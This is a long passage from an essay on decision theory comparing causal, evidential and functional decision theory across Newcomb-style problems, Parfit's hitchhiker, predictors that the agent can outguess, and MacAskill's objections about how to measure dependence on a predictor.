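"Halfers" would give tails a probability of 1/2 and divide it equally between the real agent and the simulated one, so *c* is 1/4. "Thirders" would count three equally likely positions (real after heads, real after tails, and simulated after tails), so *c* is 1/3. With the usual sums, Carl should one-box either way. If the visible box held $400,000, a thirder would compare $333,333 for one-boxing with $266,667 for two-boxing and one-box, while a halfer would compare $250,000 with $300,000 and two-box. Eve and Fiona would both one-box, because they would expect $750,000 from one-boxing and $650,000 from two-boxing.

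Thirding brings Carl's break-even point into line with theirs. If the predictor simulates the agent with probability *s* and otherwise fills the box at random, a thirder's credence that she is the simulation is *s*/(1 + *s*). The inequality for CDT then reduces to

$$s\times 1{,}000{,}000 > 1{,}000$$

The evidential gap and the functional gap are also both *s*, so all three theories switch to one-boxing at *s* = 0.001. This agreement has limits, however. Cooper and colleagues find that if the prediction jumps abruptly as the agent's probability of choosing an act changes, then in some cases no reasonable view about self-location will always lead CDT to the policy the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance.

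Carl can also lose his reason to one-box if the predictor runs more simulations. Suppose it runs three and predicts whatever the majority choose. If he is one of them, his choice affects the prediction only if the other two disagree. But they are copies of him with the same evidence, and if he is sure they will choose alike, he concludes that his choice can't change the majority and takes both boxes. If he thinks he is equally likely to be any of the three simulations or the real agent, he will one-box only if he thinks the chance that the other two disagree is greater than 1 in 3,000. The chance could be that high if the simulations occasionally made independent mistakes. Fiona one-boxes even if the simulations never make mistakes, because the output of her decision function determines what all three do.

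### Prediction without a duplicate

The causal argument fails if the predictor never creates anything that the agent could be. One reply to *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* suggests that a predictor might forecast the agent's choice accurately without explicitly simulating her. It also offers the possible answer that any sufficiently accurate model of a conscious agent must itself be conscious.

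*Simulation-aware causal decision theory* argues that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a simulator, because an agent could make an unpredictable choice by using any mental process that the predictor couldn't follow. That matters if the agent wants to be unpredictable, but many agents don't try to be. A predictor that knows that Carl obeys equation 3, and that he is certain he isn't a simulation, can work out in two lines of algebra that he will value two-boxing at $1,000 more than one-boxing. It will then predict him perfectly without running a conscious simulation that Carl might be.

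Neal's claim that near-perfect prediction requires simulation is more plausible for human beings, who may think about the problem for hours and change their minds. But it doesn't apply to cruder predictions, such as those of the acquaintance who tries to follow the agent's reasoning and is right 60 percent of the time. The agent can be practically certain that she isn't his simulation of her, so CDT recommends two-boxing. His prediction still depends on her decision function, though, and the functional gap of 0.2 is enough for FDT to recommend one-boxing.

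The acquaintance separates the two theories more clearly than Omega does, because an agent would find it hard to be 99.9 percent sure that a superintelligence from another galaxy hasn't simulated her. Without that certainty, Carl may one-box as Fiona does. Lower accuracy isn't enough, since the predictor with the coin is right only 75 percent of the time and still gives Carl a reason to one-box. The theories separate only if the agent knows that the predictor's method doesn't involve duplicating her.

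Cooper and colleagues suggest that CDT could recommend one-boxing even without a literal simulation. If an agent expects something to act exactly as she does, perhaps she should treat it as a copy of herself, even if it is only a prediction in the predictor's mind. She could then think that she might be the prediction. This is hard to accept for the acquaintance's rough guess, which has none of her experiences and matches her choice only 60 percent of the time. The suggestion also seems to go further than a causal decision theorist would want. The result of a very accurate genetic test matches her choice too, and if she could think that she might be that result, CDT would recommend one-boxing there, as EDT does.

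Without that suggestion, CDT treats two equally accurate predictors differently if one simulates the agent and the other has only an abstract model of her. Barnett argues that a decision theory should treat dependence on predictors as relevant if and only if it treats dependence on simulations as relevant, because a reliable prediction can play the same role as a twin's choice. A causal decision theorist can reply that her present choice could be the one that fills the box only if the predictor simulates her. MacAskill objects to FDT that the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on whether the predictor was simulating the agent or using some other method. His objection applies equally to a causal decision theorist who one-boxes only when the predictor simulates her.

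## Predictors that the agent can mislead or outguess

An acquaintance who predicts Fiona's choice relies partly on how she comes across, and she has some control over that. If she could pass for a one-boxer while planning to take both boxes, her decision would make little difference to his guess. She might also be cleverer than the predictor and work out its prediction before she chooses. Faking has to be almost perfect to change FDT's advice, and it causes the theory less trouble than outguessing does.

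### Parfit's hitchhiker

In a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a hitchhiker is dying in the desert when a driver offers her a ride to the city in exchange for $1,000, which she must withdraw from a cash machine when they arrive. The driver cannot enforce this, but can detect lies with 99 percent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares set the cost of being left in the desert at $1,000,000 and ask whether she should pay once she is safely in the city.

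Carl refuses, because he is already safe and paying would not make him any safer. Eve refuses too. She one-boxes in Newcomb's problem because her choice is evidence about a box she can't see into, but here she can see that the driver rescued her:

$$P(\text{rescued}\mid \text{pay, in the city}) = P(\text{rescued}\mid \text{refuse, in the city}) = 1$$

The evidential gap is therefore zero, whether the driver is right 60 percent of the time or 99.9999 percent. (There is an odd exception if Eve is certain that the driver never makes a mistake. Refusing would then have a probability of zero once she reached the city, so paying would be the only act she could evaluate.)

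Yudkowsky and Soares assume that Carl and Eve, in the desert, are smart enough to foresee that they would refuse to pay on arrival. Neither can therefore sincerely promise to pay, and the driver will almost certainly leave them there. A lie detector checks what someone believes he will do, so a more naive Carl, who wrongly believed that he would pay, would pass the driver's test and then change his mind at the cash machine.

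Fiona pays. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes FDT as combining an alternative notion of causality with "updatelessness", which means choosing as if one had not learned what one now knows. Updatelessness makes Fiona choose differently from Eve, who would also have gladly committed herself to paying before the driver looked at her.

### How well the agent would have to lie

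Suppose the driver would rescue Fiona with probability *r* if she were sincerely going to pay, and with probability *s* if she were going to refuse but pretended otherwise. Compared with being left in the desert, the policy of paying is worth *r* × ($1,000,000 − $1,000) and the policy of refusing is worth *s* × $1,000,000. FDT therefore recommends paying when

$$(r-s)\times 1{,}000{,}000 > r\times 1{,}000$$

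The left side is the value of a better chance of rescue, and the right side is the expected cost of the payment, which she owes only if the driver rescues her. The results below use *r* = 0.99.

| Chance *s* that the driver believes her if she lies | Value of the better chance of rescue | Expected payment | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $980,000 | $990 | Pay |
| 0.5 | $490,000 | $990 | Pay |
| 0.95 | $40,000 | $990 | Pay |
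| 0.9895 | $500 | $990 | Refuse |

The break-even point is just above *s* = 0.989, so refusing to pay is worthwhile for Fiona only if she can lie almost as convincingly as she tells the truth. At *s* = 0.95, the driver catches only one liar in 20 and, if half of all hitchhikers were liars, would judge only 52 percent of hitchhikers correctly. Fiona would still pay at that level of accuracy.

These probabilities are for Fiona, not for hitchhikers in general. If the driver judged people only by whether they had open faces, *s* would equal *r* for her and she would keep the $1,000, just as she takes both boxes when the predictor bases its prediction on her nationality.

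An actor or a practised con artist might also bring *s* close to *r*. Someone who can't act may instead be able to become genuinely willing to pay, perhaps by dwelling on how grateful she is. Fiona doesn't need to do this, because she is already willing.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the hitchhiker's problem is equivalent to Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The driver rescues the hitchhiker only if the driver expects her to pay $1,000 in the city, and the predictor provides the million only if it expects her to leave $1,000 behind when she sees two full boxes. Yet many people would pay the driver and take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the framing is responsible, because Newcomb's problem draws attention to the money and the hitchhiker's problem to dying, and refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. According to *Characterising Decision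 Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, Carl and Eve average $11,000 with the transparent boxes against a 99 percent predictor, because they almost always find the large box empty.

The hitchhiker's problem is an easier test of FDT than MacAskill's Bomb, although Fiona ignores what she can see in both. In Bomb, her policy makes her die terribly in a situation that almost never arises, whereas here it makes her pay a modest sum in the situation it almost always leads to.

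### A shrewd judge of character

A variant called pragmatic FDT is more pessimistic about human predictors. An agent who follows it looks for a process elsewhere that matches her own decision process in a way she can both check and benefit from. If she can't find one, she follows CDT. Against a predictor that simulates her, she one-boxes. Against a human judge with a good instinct for who will one-box, she would like to convey that she will take one box if the judge is perceptive enough to see it, and both boxes otherwise. Such a conditional plan is hard to convey without stating it, except perhaps to someone who knows her well. So she usually takes both boxes, and the judge usually predicts this.

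At the usual stakes, this advice is right only if the judge is good at recognizing two-boxers but almost incapable of recognizing one-boxers. Someone who assumes that any sensible person takes both boxes would fit that description, but someone who reads people well would not. Suppose he correctly foresees her two-boxing 80 percent of the time, so that she still finds the million 20 percent of the time. Two-boxing is then the better policy only if he would fill the box no more than 20.1 percent of the time if she sincerely intended to one-box. If the prize were only $10,000, that limit would rise to 30 percent, and the advice would apply to many more judges.

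Soares, the co-inventor of FDT, argues in *Newcomblike problems are the norm* that people constantly reveal how they make decisions and use what others reveal. They form first impressions within moments, notice expressions that nobody can fully control, and get to know one another before making important decisions. When he worked at Google, he sometimes needed half a dozen team leads to approve a project, and he pitched it to each in the way he thought would appeal to them. He accepts that con men can seem honest and that shy, honest people can seem shifty, but thinks that a partial correlation is enough to cause trouble for CDT.

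He also knows at least two unreliable people who can't hold down jobs and who blame bad luck. Each thinks he is acting in his own interest whenever he lets someone down, but neither can be unreliable and still seem reliable. In terms of the hitchhiker's problem, *s* is well below *r* for both of them.

His most precise example is a job interview. The candidate's manner on arrival determines whether the interviewer is inclined to hire him, and the candidate then decides whether to be bold or timid.

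| | Arrives looking confident | Arrives looking shy |
|---|---|---|
| Acts boldly | $100,000 | −$10 |
| Acts timidly | $100,000 | $0 |

Once the interview has started, being timid is never worse than being bold and is sometimes $10 better, because nobody laughs at a candidate who looks shy and stays timid. But someone who knows that he is going to be timid arrives looking shy and doesn't get the job. Soares makes this connection certain, but boldness could still be the better policy if the connection were extremely weak. If a candidate who is going to be bold looks confident 90 percent of the time, boldness is better as long as planning to be timid would lower that probability by more than one in 100,000. The threshold is this low because the job is worth $100,000 and avoiding the embarrassment is worth only $10.

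A commenter on the essay objects that a correlation between someone's signals and her choice isn't enough, since the smoking lesion problem has one too. The signals would have to change if she changed her disposition. Soares's definition includes this condition in a parenthesis, but not all his evidence meets it. For example, he says that people may form impressions from still photographs. A photograph could reveal a lasting trait, but it can hardly show what its subject will decide next week after thinking it over. His unreliable acquaintances are better evidence, because their unreliability apparently shows in how they deal with people.

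Another commenter doubts that these cases call for a new decision theory, because an ordinary causal reasoner who expects to meet people again can consider how his conduct will affect his reputation. Soares acknowledges that one can argue this about repeated encounters, though he disagrees somewhat. He adds that a sense of honour, which may have developed in small tribes where people met repeatedly, also helps people in dealing with strangers. Someone who values keeping her word at more than $1,000 will pay the driver whichever of the three theories she follows.

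*Real-Life Newcomb Problems?* argues that the rival theories rarely disagree, and that the cases in which they do can often be handled by changing other parts of the description, such as by counting honour as part of the payoff. Schwarz is less dismissive in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, which comments on a chapter by Arif Ahmed. The chapter accepts only versions of the prisoner's dilemma as realistic. Schwarz replies that nobody needs to find a suitable predictor, because an agent faces Newcomb's problem as long as she believes that someone has predicted her choice. That belief may be enough to make Eve and Carl disagree. Fiona also needs to believe that the prediction would have been different if she had been going to choose differently.

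Another comment on Soares's essay describes a hitchhiker who reaches the city and hears an argument against paying that she had never considered. The argument could not have affected her face when the driver read it in the desert, so it seems she could act on the argument without having reduced her chance of rescue. But the driver might have noticed that she was the sort of person who breaks promises when she hears a clever argument, which would already have reduced that chance. If the driver did not notice, she resembles the naive Carl and keeps the money.

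### An agent who can calculate the prediction

Philosophers and programmers discussing this kind of advantage usually start from a more extreme case. Gary Drescher proposed the Agent Simulates Predictor problem in April 2010, distilling it from prisoner's dilemmas that Wei Dai and others had discussed. The LessWrong contributor cousin_it published the problem in 2011 in *Example decision theory problem*. In it, the agent has far more computing power than the predictor and knows exactly how the predictor works. The predictor can't simulate the agent in full, but it can reason about her in general terms.

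The agent first simulates the predictor step by step until she learns its prediction. She then treats the contents of the opaque box as settled. In Drescher's words, "the agent does not regard the prediction outcome as contingent on the agent's computation". Whichever prediction she finds, taking both boxes gets her $1,000 more than taking only the opaque one, so she will take both.

The predictor can reason, without simulating her, that an agent of this sort will calculate its prediction and take both boxes whatever the prediction is. It therefore predicts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty. When the agent runs her simulation, she learns that the box is empty, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. If she had been unable to calculate the prediction, she might have reasoned only that it would match her choice, taken one box and won the million. The causal argument for one-boxing doesn't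 help her either, because the weak predictor has not made a simulated duplicate that she might be.

One commenter on cousin_it's post thought the story contradicted itself, because the agent reasons as if the prediction would be the same whatever she did, while the predictor foresees what she does. But both can be true of the same events. The predictor correctly predicts that the agent will two-box, she correctly calculates that prediction, and she then two-boxes.

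People can face a mild version of this without a computer. Suppose a woman knows her uncle so well that she can always tell what he will expect of her, and he sets up the two boxes. She will take both whether or not she concludes that he trusts her to take only one. Her uncle can't follow all her reasoning, but he knows her well enough to predict this, so he leaves the opaque box empty.

*Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* models the agent and the predictor as programs that search for proofs. The agent looks for a proof that one of its acts leads to $1,001,000, then $1,000,000, then $1,000, and finally nothing, and performs the first act for which it finds such a proof. The predictor looks for a proof that the agent will take one box or that it will take both, and leaves the opaque box empty if it finds neither. One program uses Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole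 numbers, and can search for as long as it needs. The other can search only proofs up to a certain length, but it uses ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, which are strong enough to show that Peano arithmetic never proves anything false.

| | Agent | Predictor | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent trusts predictor | ZFC, limited length | Peano arithmetic, no limit | One-boxes and gets $1,000,000 |
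| Agent simulates predictor | Peano arithmetic, no limit | ZFC, limited length | Two-boxes and gets $1,000 |

When the agent has the stronger axioms, it can prove that it will one-box if and only if the predictor finds a proof that it will. The agent can't work out the prediction independently, but it can prove that one-boxing leads to a million. It finds no proof of a better outcome, so it takes one box. The predictor can follow the agent's finite calculation, prove that the agent one-boxes, and fill the box.

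When they swap methods, the predictor's search is short enough for the agent to reproduce. If the predictor had filled the box, the agent could prove that two-boxing leads to $1,001,000, the first result on its list, and would take both boxes. If the predictor had left the box empty, the agent could prove that two-boxing leads to $1,000, would find no proof of anything better, and would again take both. The predictor can prove that the agent two-boxes either way, so it leaves the box empty.

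The extra computing power seems to have cost the agent $999,000, although the swap also gave it weaker axioms. A commenter on the model suggests that these axioms might justify the agent's choice. In the losing case, the agent can't prove from its axioms that the predictor's axioms are consistent, so as far as it can tell the predictor might be unreliable, and it may be right to take both boxes. The commenter still worries that the agent can prove that one-boxing would pay nothing but can't find a proof that it would pay $1 million.

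These agents follow versions of UDT, the close relative of FDT, and we can't use the model to determine what Fiona should do. If her graph keeps its arrow from her decision function to the prediction even after she has calculated the prediction, she will one-box, as she does when both boxes are transparent. But she would then have to suppose that a calculation she has just completed had a different result.

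In his comments on MacAskill's draft, Demski agrees that FDT seems to two-box more often than its supporters would like, and that toy formal theories in the spirit of FDT fail at Agent Simulates Predictor. He prefers to treat such failures as requirements for a better account of what would follow if a function had a different output. He says one-boxing against a strong predictor was comparatively easy to formalize, and researchers can now look for ways to one-box more generally. This is a reasonable research plan, but there is not yet a theory of what an agent should do when she can calculate her predictor's answer.

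In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) explores ways for an agent to limit what it can foresee. For example, a powerful agent might decide early, using only a small part of its computing power. It would then never calculate the prediction, and a weak predictor could follow its reasoning. The woman with the trusting uncle could do much the same by resolving to take one box before she thought about what he expected. This would work only if her uncle could tell that she was the sort of person who does that.

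Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox*, applies Bayes's rule to the opposite imbalance, in which the player believes that the predictor has all her information and more. Hoang proves that even then, whether one-boxing is best depends on what the player believes about the predictor's additional data.

### Doing the opposite

Drescher's agent calculates the prediction but doesn't try to prove it wrong. An agent who did try could show that no method of prediction is right about everyone.

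*Uncomputability and free will* (2012) argues that no algorithm can work out in a finite time, for every agent, whether she will choose 0 or 1, even given a complete description of her. For any proposed algorithm, one could build an agent who runs it on her own description and chooses the opposite of its answer. The algorithm must then either be wrong about her or never finish. Alan Turing used the same kind of argument to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt.

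In Newcomb's problem, the contrary agent takes both boxes if she calculates that the predictor expects one-boxing, and one box if she calculates that it expects two-boxing. If the predictor fills the opaque box, it is wrong and she gets $1,001,000. If it leaves the box empty, it is also wrong, but she gets nothing. A predictor that has to decide by a deadline and can't reach an answer can leave the box empty, as Nozick's predictor does for people who toss a coin, and the agent then gives up the visible $1,000 to prove it fallible.

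The argument doesn't show that a predictor must be wrong about anyone else. If one person in 1,000 is contrary in this way and able to run the predictor, it could still be right 99.9 percent of the time. It could be right about everyone it meets if none of them has the computing power and the knowledge of its methods needed to run it. Most people couldn't run Omega in their heads. The argument therefore gives someone stating the problem some reason to call the predictor almost infallible rather than infallible, but it doesn't put any particular limit on the predictor's accuracy.

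With transparent boxes, the agent needs no computing power to learn the prediction, because she can see whether the large box is full. If the predictor had to foresee whether she would take one box or both, she could defeat even the most powerful predictor by taking both when the large box was full and only the large box when it was empty. Drescher's version of the transparent problem avoids this. The predictor fills the large box only if it predicts that she would leave the $1,000 behind *on seeing two full boxes*. The contrary agent would take both, so the predictor leaves the large box empty. She then takes only the empty box, but the predictor isn't wrong, because it made no prediction about what she would do if the large box was empty.

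A predictor can also outguess the agent. In a comment on *Extensive-form games as a model of UDT*, Scott Garrabrant imagines that Omega simulates an agent who is a deterministic program, and puts a dollar in whichever of two boxes it predicts she won't pick. She can't win the dollar by thinking harder, because the simulation does the same thinking and Omega puts the dollar in the other box. She needs a source of randomness that Omega can't simulate, such as a coin.

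## Whether there is a line between a correlation and a prediction

Fiona, who follows FDT, takes both boxes when the predictor tests her genes and one box when the predictor is an acquaintance who tries to follow her reasoning. Many possible predictors fall between these two. MacAskill argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that no sharp line separates a statistical regularity from a prediction, so FDT has to switch its advice at some arbitrary point. He also argues that there is no fact about whether a predictor is running the agent's decision function. FDT has a good answer to the first objection if dependence comes in degrees, but nobody has yet said how to measure those degrees.

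### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill starts with a physical process, *S*, similar to the lesion in the smoking problem. *S* tends both to make people one-box and to put money in the opaque box. Fiona takes both boxes, because *S* would be the same whatever her decision function returned.

Now suppose that *S* affects the box only through a person, who inspects *S*, sees that it will make the agent one-box, and puts in the million. MacAskill presumes that a follower of FDT would now one-box, because the person is predicting the agent's choice. He asks why it should matter so much that the influence of *S* passes through another person. That person might understand only partly, or not at all, what he is doing, and FDT would need a rule for how much understanding makes him a predictor.

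MacAskill's other sequence has no intermediary. *S* itself becomes slightly more complicated and more like an agent at each step, until it closely resembles a predictor. At some step, FDT must switch from recommending two-boxing to recommending one-boxing. MacAskill finds it very implausible that a tiny change in the physical makeup of *S* could affect what someone ought to do.

FDT doesn't have to switch in the first sequence. A commenter on the essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT, points out that *S* is still upstream of the decision in the simplest graph of the case. Someone who reads *S* and fills the box accordingly plays the same role as the genetic test, however well he understands *S*. Fiona would one-box only if he also worked out how she would reason.

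The second sequence is harder to avoid because it can end with a predictor that models Fiona's reasoning in detail, and she one-boxes when she faces such a predictor.

### Switching when the options are nearly equal

Demski replies that in any theory based on maximizing something, the recommended act will switch at some point. If one act is worth 0.999 and another is worth 1, a very small change can reverse their order. The MIRI commenter gives the example of a guest choosing between two hotels, who will at some point abruptly switch to the other if one keeps raising its price by imperceptible amounts.

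CDT switches too. Demski imagines a coin that determines which of two causal structures the agent is in, while the evidential relations stay the same. To put numbers on this, suppose there is a probability *k* that someone will fill the box after the agent chooses, based on what she did. Otherwise, a predictor filled it yesterday. Both make mistakes 1 percent of the time. Eve's calculation is the same whatever *k* is, but Carl one-boxes when

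$$k\times 0.98\times 1{,}000{,}000 > 1{,}000$$

He therefore two-boxes if *k* is 0.0010 and one-boxes if it is 0.0011.

These examples show that an abrupt change of choice is not unusual, but they don't fully answer MacAskill. The hotel guest is almost indifferent when he switches, so he would lose very little by switching too early or too late. If dependence on a decision function were all or nothing, Fiona would not be indifferent. At a single step in the sequence, one-boxing would go from being worth $1,000 less than two-boxing to being worth $979,000 more. This is more like the jump Kment accepts when an agent becomes certain that the past completely settles her choice.

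If dependence comes in degrees, the jump disappears. Suppose 1,000 steps turn the lesion into a 99 percent accurate predictor, and each adds the same amount to the functional gap.

| Steps taken | Functional gap | Lead of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −$1,000 |
| 1 | 0.00098 | −$20 |
| 2 | 0.00196 | $960 |
| 500 | 0.49 | $489,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.98 | $979,000 |

Fiona switches between the first and second steps, where the two choices are worth nearly the same to her. If the visible box held $490,000, she would switch halfway through. At the usual stakes she one-boxes for something that is still almost entirely a lesion, which sounds strange but is no stranger than one-boxing for a predictor that is barely better than a coin toss.

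The steady rise in the table is an assumption, though, and it is hard to say what would justify it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an imperfect model to a calculator that occasionally makes a mistake. An error rate measures that kind of weakness well enough, and it also works for a predictor that sometimes models the agent and sometimes goes by a trait. But it may not work for a half-built predictor, which needn't behave like a complete one that works half the time.

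A calculator that rounds every answer to the nearest thousand displays 7000 for 6288 + 1048. It would still display 7000 if the sum were 7337 instead of 7336, but it would display 9000 if the sum were 9336. To measure how much the display depends on the sum, one must choose which other sums to consider and how much weight to give each. FDT has no rule for making these choices. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that how to discover what depends on what is an open problem, and measuring the strength of the dependence is a further task.

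Fiona's own uncertainty could also smooth out the jump. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, give a general equation for agents who aren't sure which graph is right:

$$U_{\mathrm{FDT}}(a)=\sum_i\sum_{s} P(G_i)\,P(s\mid \mathtt{do}_i(\mathrm{FDT}(\underline{P},\underline{G})=a))\,u(o[a,s])$$

Here *P*(*G*ᵢ) is the agent's confidence in graph *i*, doᵢ is the do operator applied to that graph, *s* is a state of the world, and *u* is the value of the outcome that *a* and *s* produce. If Fiona has confidence *c* in a graph with an arrow to the prediction and 1 − *c* in a graph without one, the expected payoff of one-boxing exceeds that of two-boxing by 980,000*c* − 1,000 dollars. Her confidence can grow gradually even if the dependence is all or nothing. But this assumes that one of the graphs is correct, and MacAskill's other objection is that there may be no correct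 graph.

### The foreign calculator

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and one from a foreign land. They are identical except that the foreign one displays a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't.

| Calculation | Ordinary display | Foreign display |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | −4 |
| 2 − 5 | −3 | 3 |

If the minus sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then reverses its sign, so the two machines run different algorithms. But people in the foreign land may instead write a minus sign in front of positive numbers and leave it off negative ones, in which case the machines run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. MacAskill holds that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how one interprets their displays. He concludes that the same is true of an agent and a simulation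 of her, so FDT would recommend one-boxing under one interpretation of the simulation's outputs and two-boxing under another.

The calculator example doesn't support that conclusion very well. Under either interpretation, the foreign display depends on the sum, because if 2 + 2 had a different answer, the negative of 2 + 2 would be different too. Two processes can run different algorithms and still depend on the same function. The example doesn't show that MacAskill's objection also applies to dependence between different algorithms, though he believes it does.

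Reinterpreting the simulation's outputs also doesn't change how much money is in the box. Another commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* imagines an agent who answers in English and a simulation that answers in French. The agent can see that "one-box" goes with "une boîte", and that this pair of answers is better for her than the other. She can ignore differences in speed and power use between herself and the simulation because they don't affect what is in the box.

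A second argument of MacAskill's is harder to answer. Most accounts of when a physical process runs an algorithm rely on a mapping from physical states to steps in a computation. There can be many such mappings, so a single process may count as running very many algorithms at once. Suppose some process in the US economy happened to match Fiona's decision function. When she imagined her function returning a different output, she would also have to imagine a different economy, and that change might matter far more to her than the contents of the boxes. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must exclude such cases and calls this one of the main obstacles to finding one.

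Accidental matches are easy to find when there are only two possible outputs. Suppose Fiona compares ten of her past decisions, each between two options, with ten tosses of a coin. Heads can stand for either option, as long as she is consistent. The chance of a perfect match is 2 in 1,024, so if she searched a million sets of tosses, she would find about 2,000 that matched, but none of them would help her predict her eleventh decision.

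Demski thinks he needs facts about which computations are running for reasons besides decision theory, because he expects questions such as whether an organism is suffering to depend on them. He also suggests that people could treat their suppositions about a function's output as subjective, as Bayesians treat probabilities, though he concedes that more indeterminacy is still worse than less. But if these suppositions are subjective, FDT may not settle Newcomb's problem, because two agents with the same goals and the same information about the predictor could draw different graphs, and under FDT one should then take one box and the other should take two.

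### Equivalence by relabelling

Pragmatic FDT, the variant that usually two-boxes for a human judge, dates from 2026 and tries to avoid these difficulties. Its inventor doesn't attempt to say when two algorithms are really the same. He counts two processes as equivalent if relabelling the inputs and outputs of one gives the inputs and outputs of the other. If *f* is the function that describes how one process behaves, *g* is the function for the other, and φ is the relabelling, then for every input *x* that φ covers,

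$$g(\varphi(x))=\varphi(f(x))$$

For the two calculators, φ keeps the question the same and reverses the sign of the answer. If *x* is 2 + 2, both sides of the equation equal −4, so the calculators are equivalent whatever the foreign minus sign means. The relabelling can leave out details, such as how hard someone presses the keys. It can also be incomplete, so the calculators can be equivalent for addition even if only one has a square-root key.

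An equivalence between some process and an agent's decisions matters to her only if she can use it. Nobody has found a usable match between the US economy and a person's decisions, so the economy doesn't meet this condition.

The inventor accepts that this theory's recommendation switches abruptly, and thinks it may do so more than once. As a predictor improves from looking up nationalities to running a full simulation, the agent switches from taking two boxes to taking one. If she then becomes clever enough to tell whether she is in the simulation, she takes one box there and two in reality. He does not consider these switches arbitrary, because each occurs where an exploitable match appears or changes.

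The equation also suggests that we can tell a model from a trait by changing the problem. If the prize in the opaque box were only $500, Fiona would take both boxes and so would a simulation of her, while her genes would stay the same. A genetic test may predict her choice very well at the usual stakes, but no relabelling can make a fixed gene vary with the problem as her decisions do.

Even so, some cases fall in between. A predictor might have a table showing how often people of Fiona's age, nationality and genetic makeup one-box for each possible prize. Its predictions would change with the stakes, much as her choices do, although it had never modelled anyone's reasoning. With more columns in the table, its predictions would match her choices in more problems.

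The equation also doesn't allow an input to match partially, so the acquaintance who is right 60 percent of the time will often fail to satisfy it. The inventor discusses a similar case, a simple program that plays rock-paper-scissors by looking for patterns in its opponent's recent throws. A follower of CDT might expect to do as well against it as against anyone else, and then keep losing. Pragmatic FDT compares her options using the results she would actually get against the program, so it might recommend not playing. That recommendation is sensible, but it is based on the program's success rate rather than an exact relabelling. We can't tell a rough model of her reasoning from a good genetic test by success rate alone.

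Someone also has to find the matches, and the inventor lets the agent use every tool of human reasoning and common sense to do it. He asks whether this is cheating, since a definition of fairness wouldn't be formal if its main step was to ask a person whether something was fair. He answers that human judgement only supplies facts about the world. If a story says that a driver can read faces, there must be some reason to believe it, and the agent may as well have that information, because a sufficiently powerful algorithm would have found it for itself. He calls this a sensitive point and hopes that people will argue with him about it.

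His answer works for facts about the predictor's method, such as whether it runs a simulation or looks at a passport. But the agent must also decide which matches are coincidences and which would survive a change in her decision. He rejects the match between a choice and a gene because accepting it would require seeing the gene change with the decision. Nobody sees a finished prediction change with the decision either, since the agent decides only once. People have to judge, from what they know of the two mechanisms, that a different decision would have meant a different simulation but the same gene. The arrows in Fiona's graph depend on that judgement, so pragmatic FDT still needs a person to do the hardest part.

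CDT also needs a graph, although Judea Pearl's work gives it a method for inferring causes from observation and experiment. Demski doubts that this always makes causes easier to learn about. A robot repeatedly playing the prisoner's dilemma against an exact simulation of itself might find it easier to infer that it controlled the copy than to discover that they were running on separate computers. He may be right about exact copies, which would agree with the robot every time, but rough human predictors provide much messier evidence.

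### When two ways of reasoning are similar

Levinstein and Soares admit that there is "as yet no full theory of counterlogicals or functional similarity". A counterlogical is a supposition that contradicts logic, such as a sum having a different answer. They say that FDT needs a better-developed theory of both to succeed, unless someone finds another way to specify FDT. They also say that the dependencies are clear in all the problems they discuss.

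Two of Levinstein and Soares's examples are less clear when compared. In one, 99 percent of blue-eyed people two-box, and the predictor looks only at eye color. A blue-eyed follower of FDT sees no dependence between the prediction and her decision, so she takes both boxes. In the other, Death finds people using an appointment book that lists where they will be. Levinstein and Soares hold that the book's entry depends on a traveller's decision procedure as long as she thinks the book is reliable, whatever means Death uses. Eye color is also a reliable guide to what blue-eyed people choose, yet Levinstein and Soares don't think a prediction based on it depends on a blue-eyed person's decision procedure.

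A footnote in *Cheating Death in Damascus* offers part of an answer, which is that an agent can partly infer these dependencies from her conditional probabilities. Once she knows her eye color, her choice gives her no further evidence about the prediction. The traveller, however, knows nothing about herself that would make her destination irrelevant to what is in the book.

This test gives the right result for eye color but the wrong one for a brain scan. If the agent had a complete description of her brain and could work out what it implied, she would learn nothing more from her choice about a prediction based on the scan. The scan would therefore count as a trait, like eye color, even though someone who used it to work through her reasoning would have an excellent model of her. MacAskill's second sequence runs between these two cases, from a bodily feature that is only correlated with a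 choice to one that contains the reasoning behind it.

Game theorists have made more progress with computer programs that can read each other's code. In Tennenholtz (2004), cooperation depended on the programs being identical, so a trivial difference could prevent it. Barasz and colleagues showed in 2014 that programs with different code can cooperate if each can prove certain facts about the other's behavior, and Critch extended this in 2019 to programs with limited computing power. In the later results, cooperation depends on what each program can prove about the other, so their code doesn't need to be similar. People who predict one another have no code to read, and an acquaintance's hunch about Fiona isn't a proof, so partial similarity between people remains as hard to define as before.

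### People who reason alike

The same difficulty affects predictions from nationality, which seemed to be the clearest case of mere correlation. Demski suggests that some Scots might choose alike because they grew up with the same fairy tale. If so, Fiona's fellow Scots are a little like imperfect copies of her.

Yudkowsky and Soares already accept that people who reason alike can depend on one another in this way. They describe an agent who must spend $1,000 to reach a voting booth and will receive $1,000,000 only if she and nine others all decide to vote. If the ten know they all follow CDT, none votes unless already convinced that the rest will. Ten followers of FDT do vote, because each expects the others to reach the same conclusion she does.

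Let *h* be the proportion of Scots whose choices would change along with Fiona's. If the predictor fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the proportion of Scots who one-box, the functional gap is *h*. At the usual stakes, Fiona one-boxes if *h* is more than 1 in 1,000. In Demski's example, *h* could be as high as 1 in 10, which would make one-boxing worth an extra $100,000 to her.

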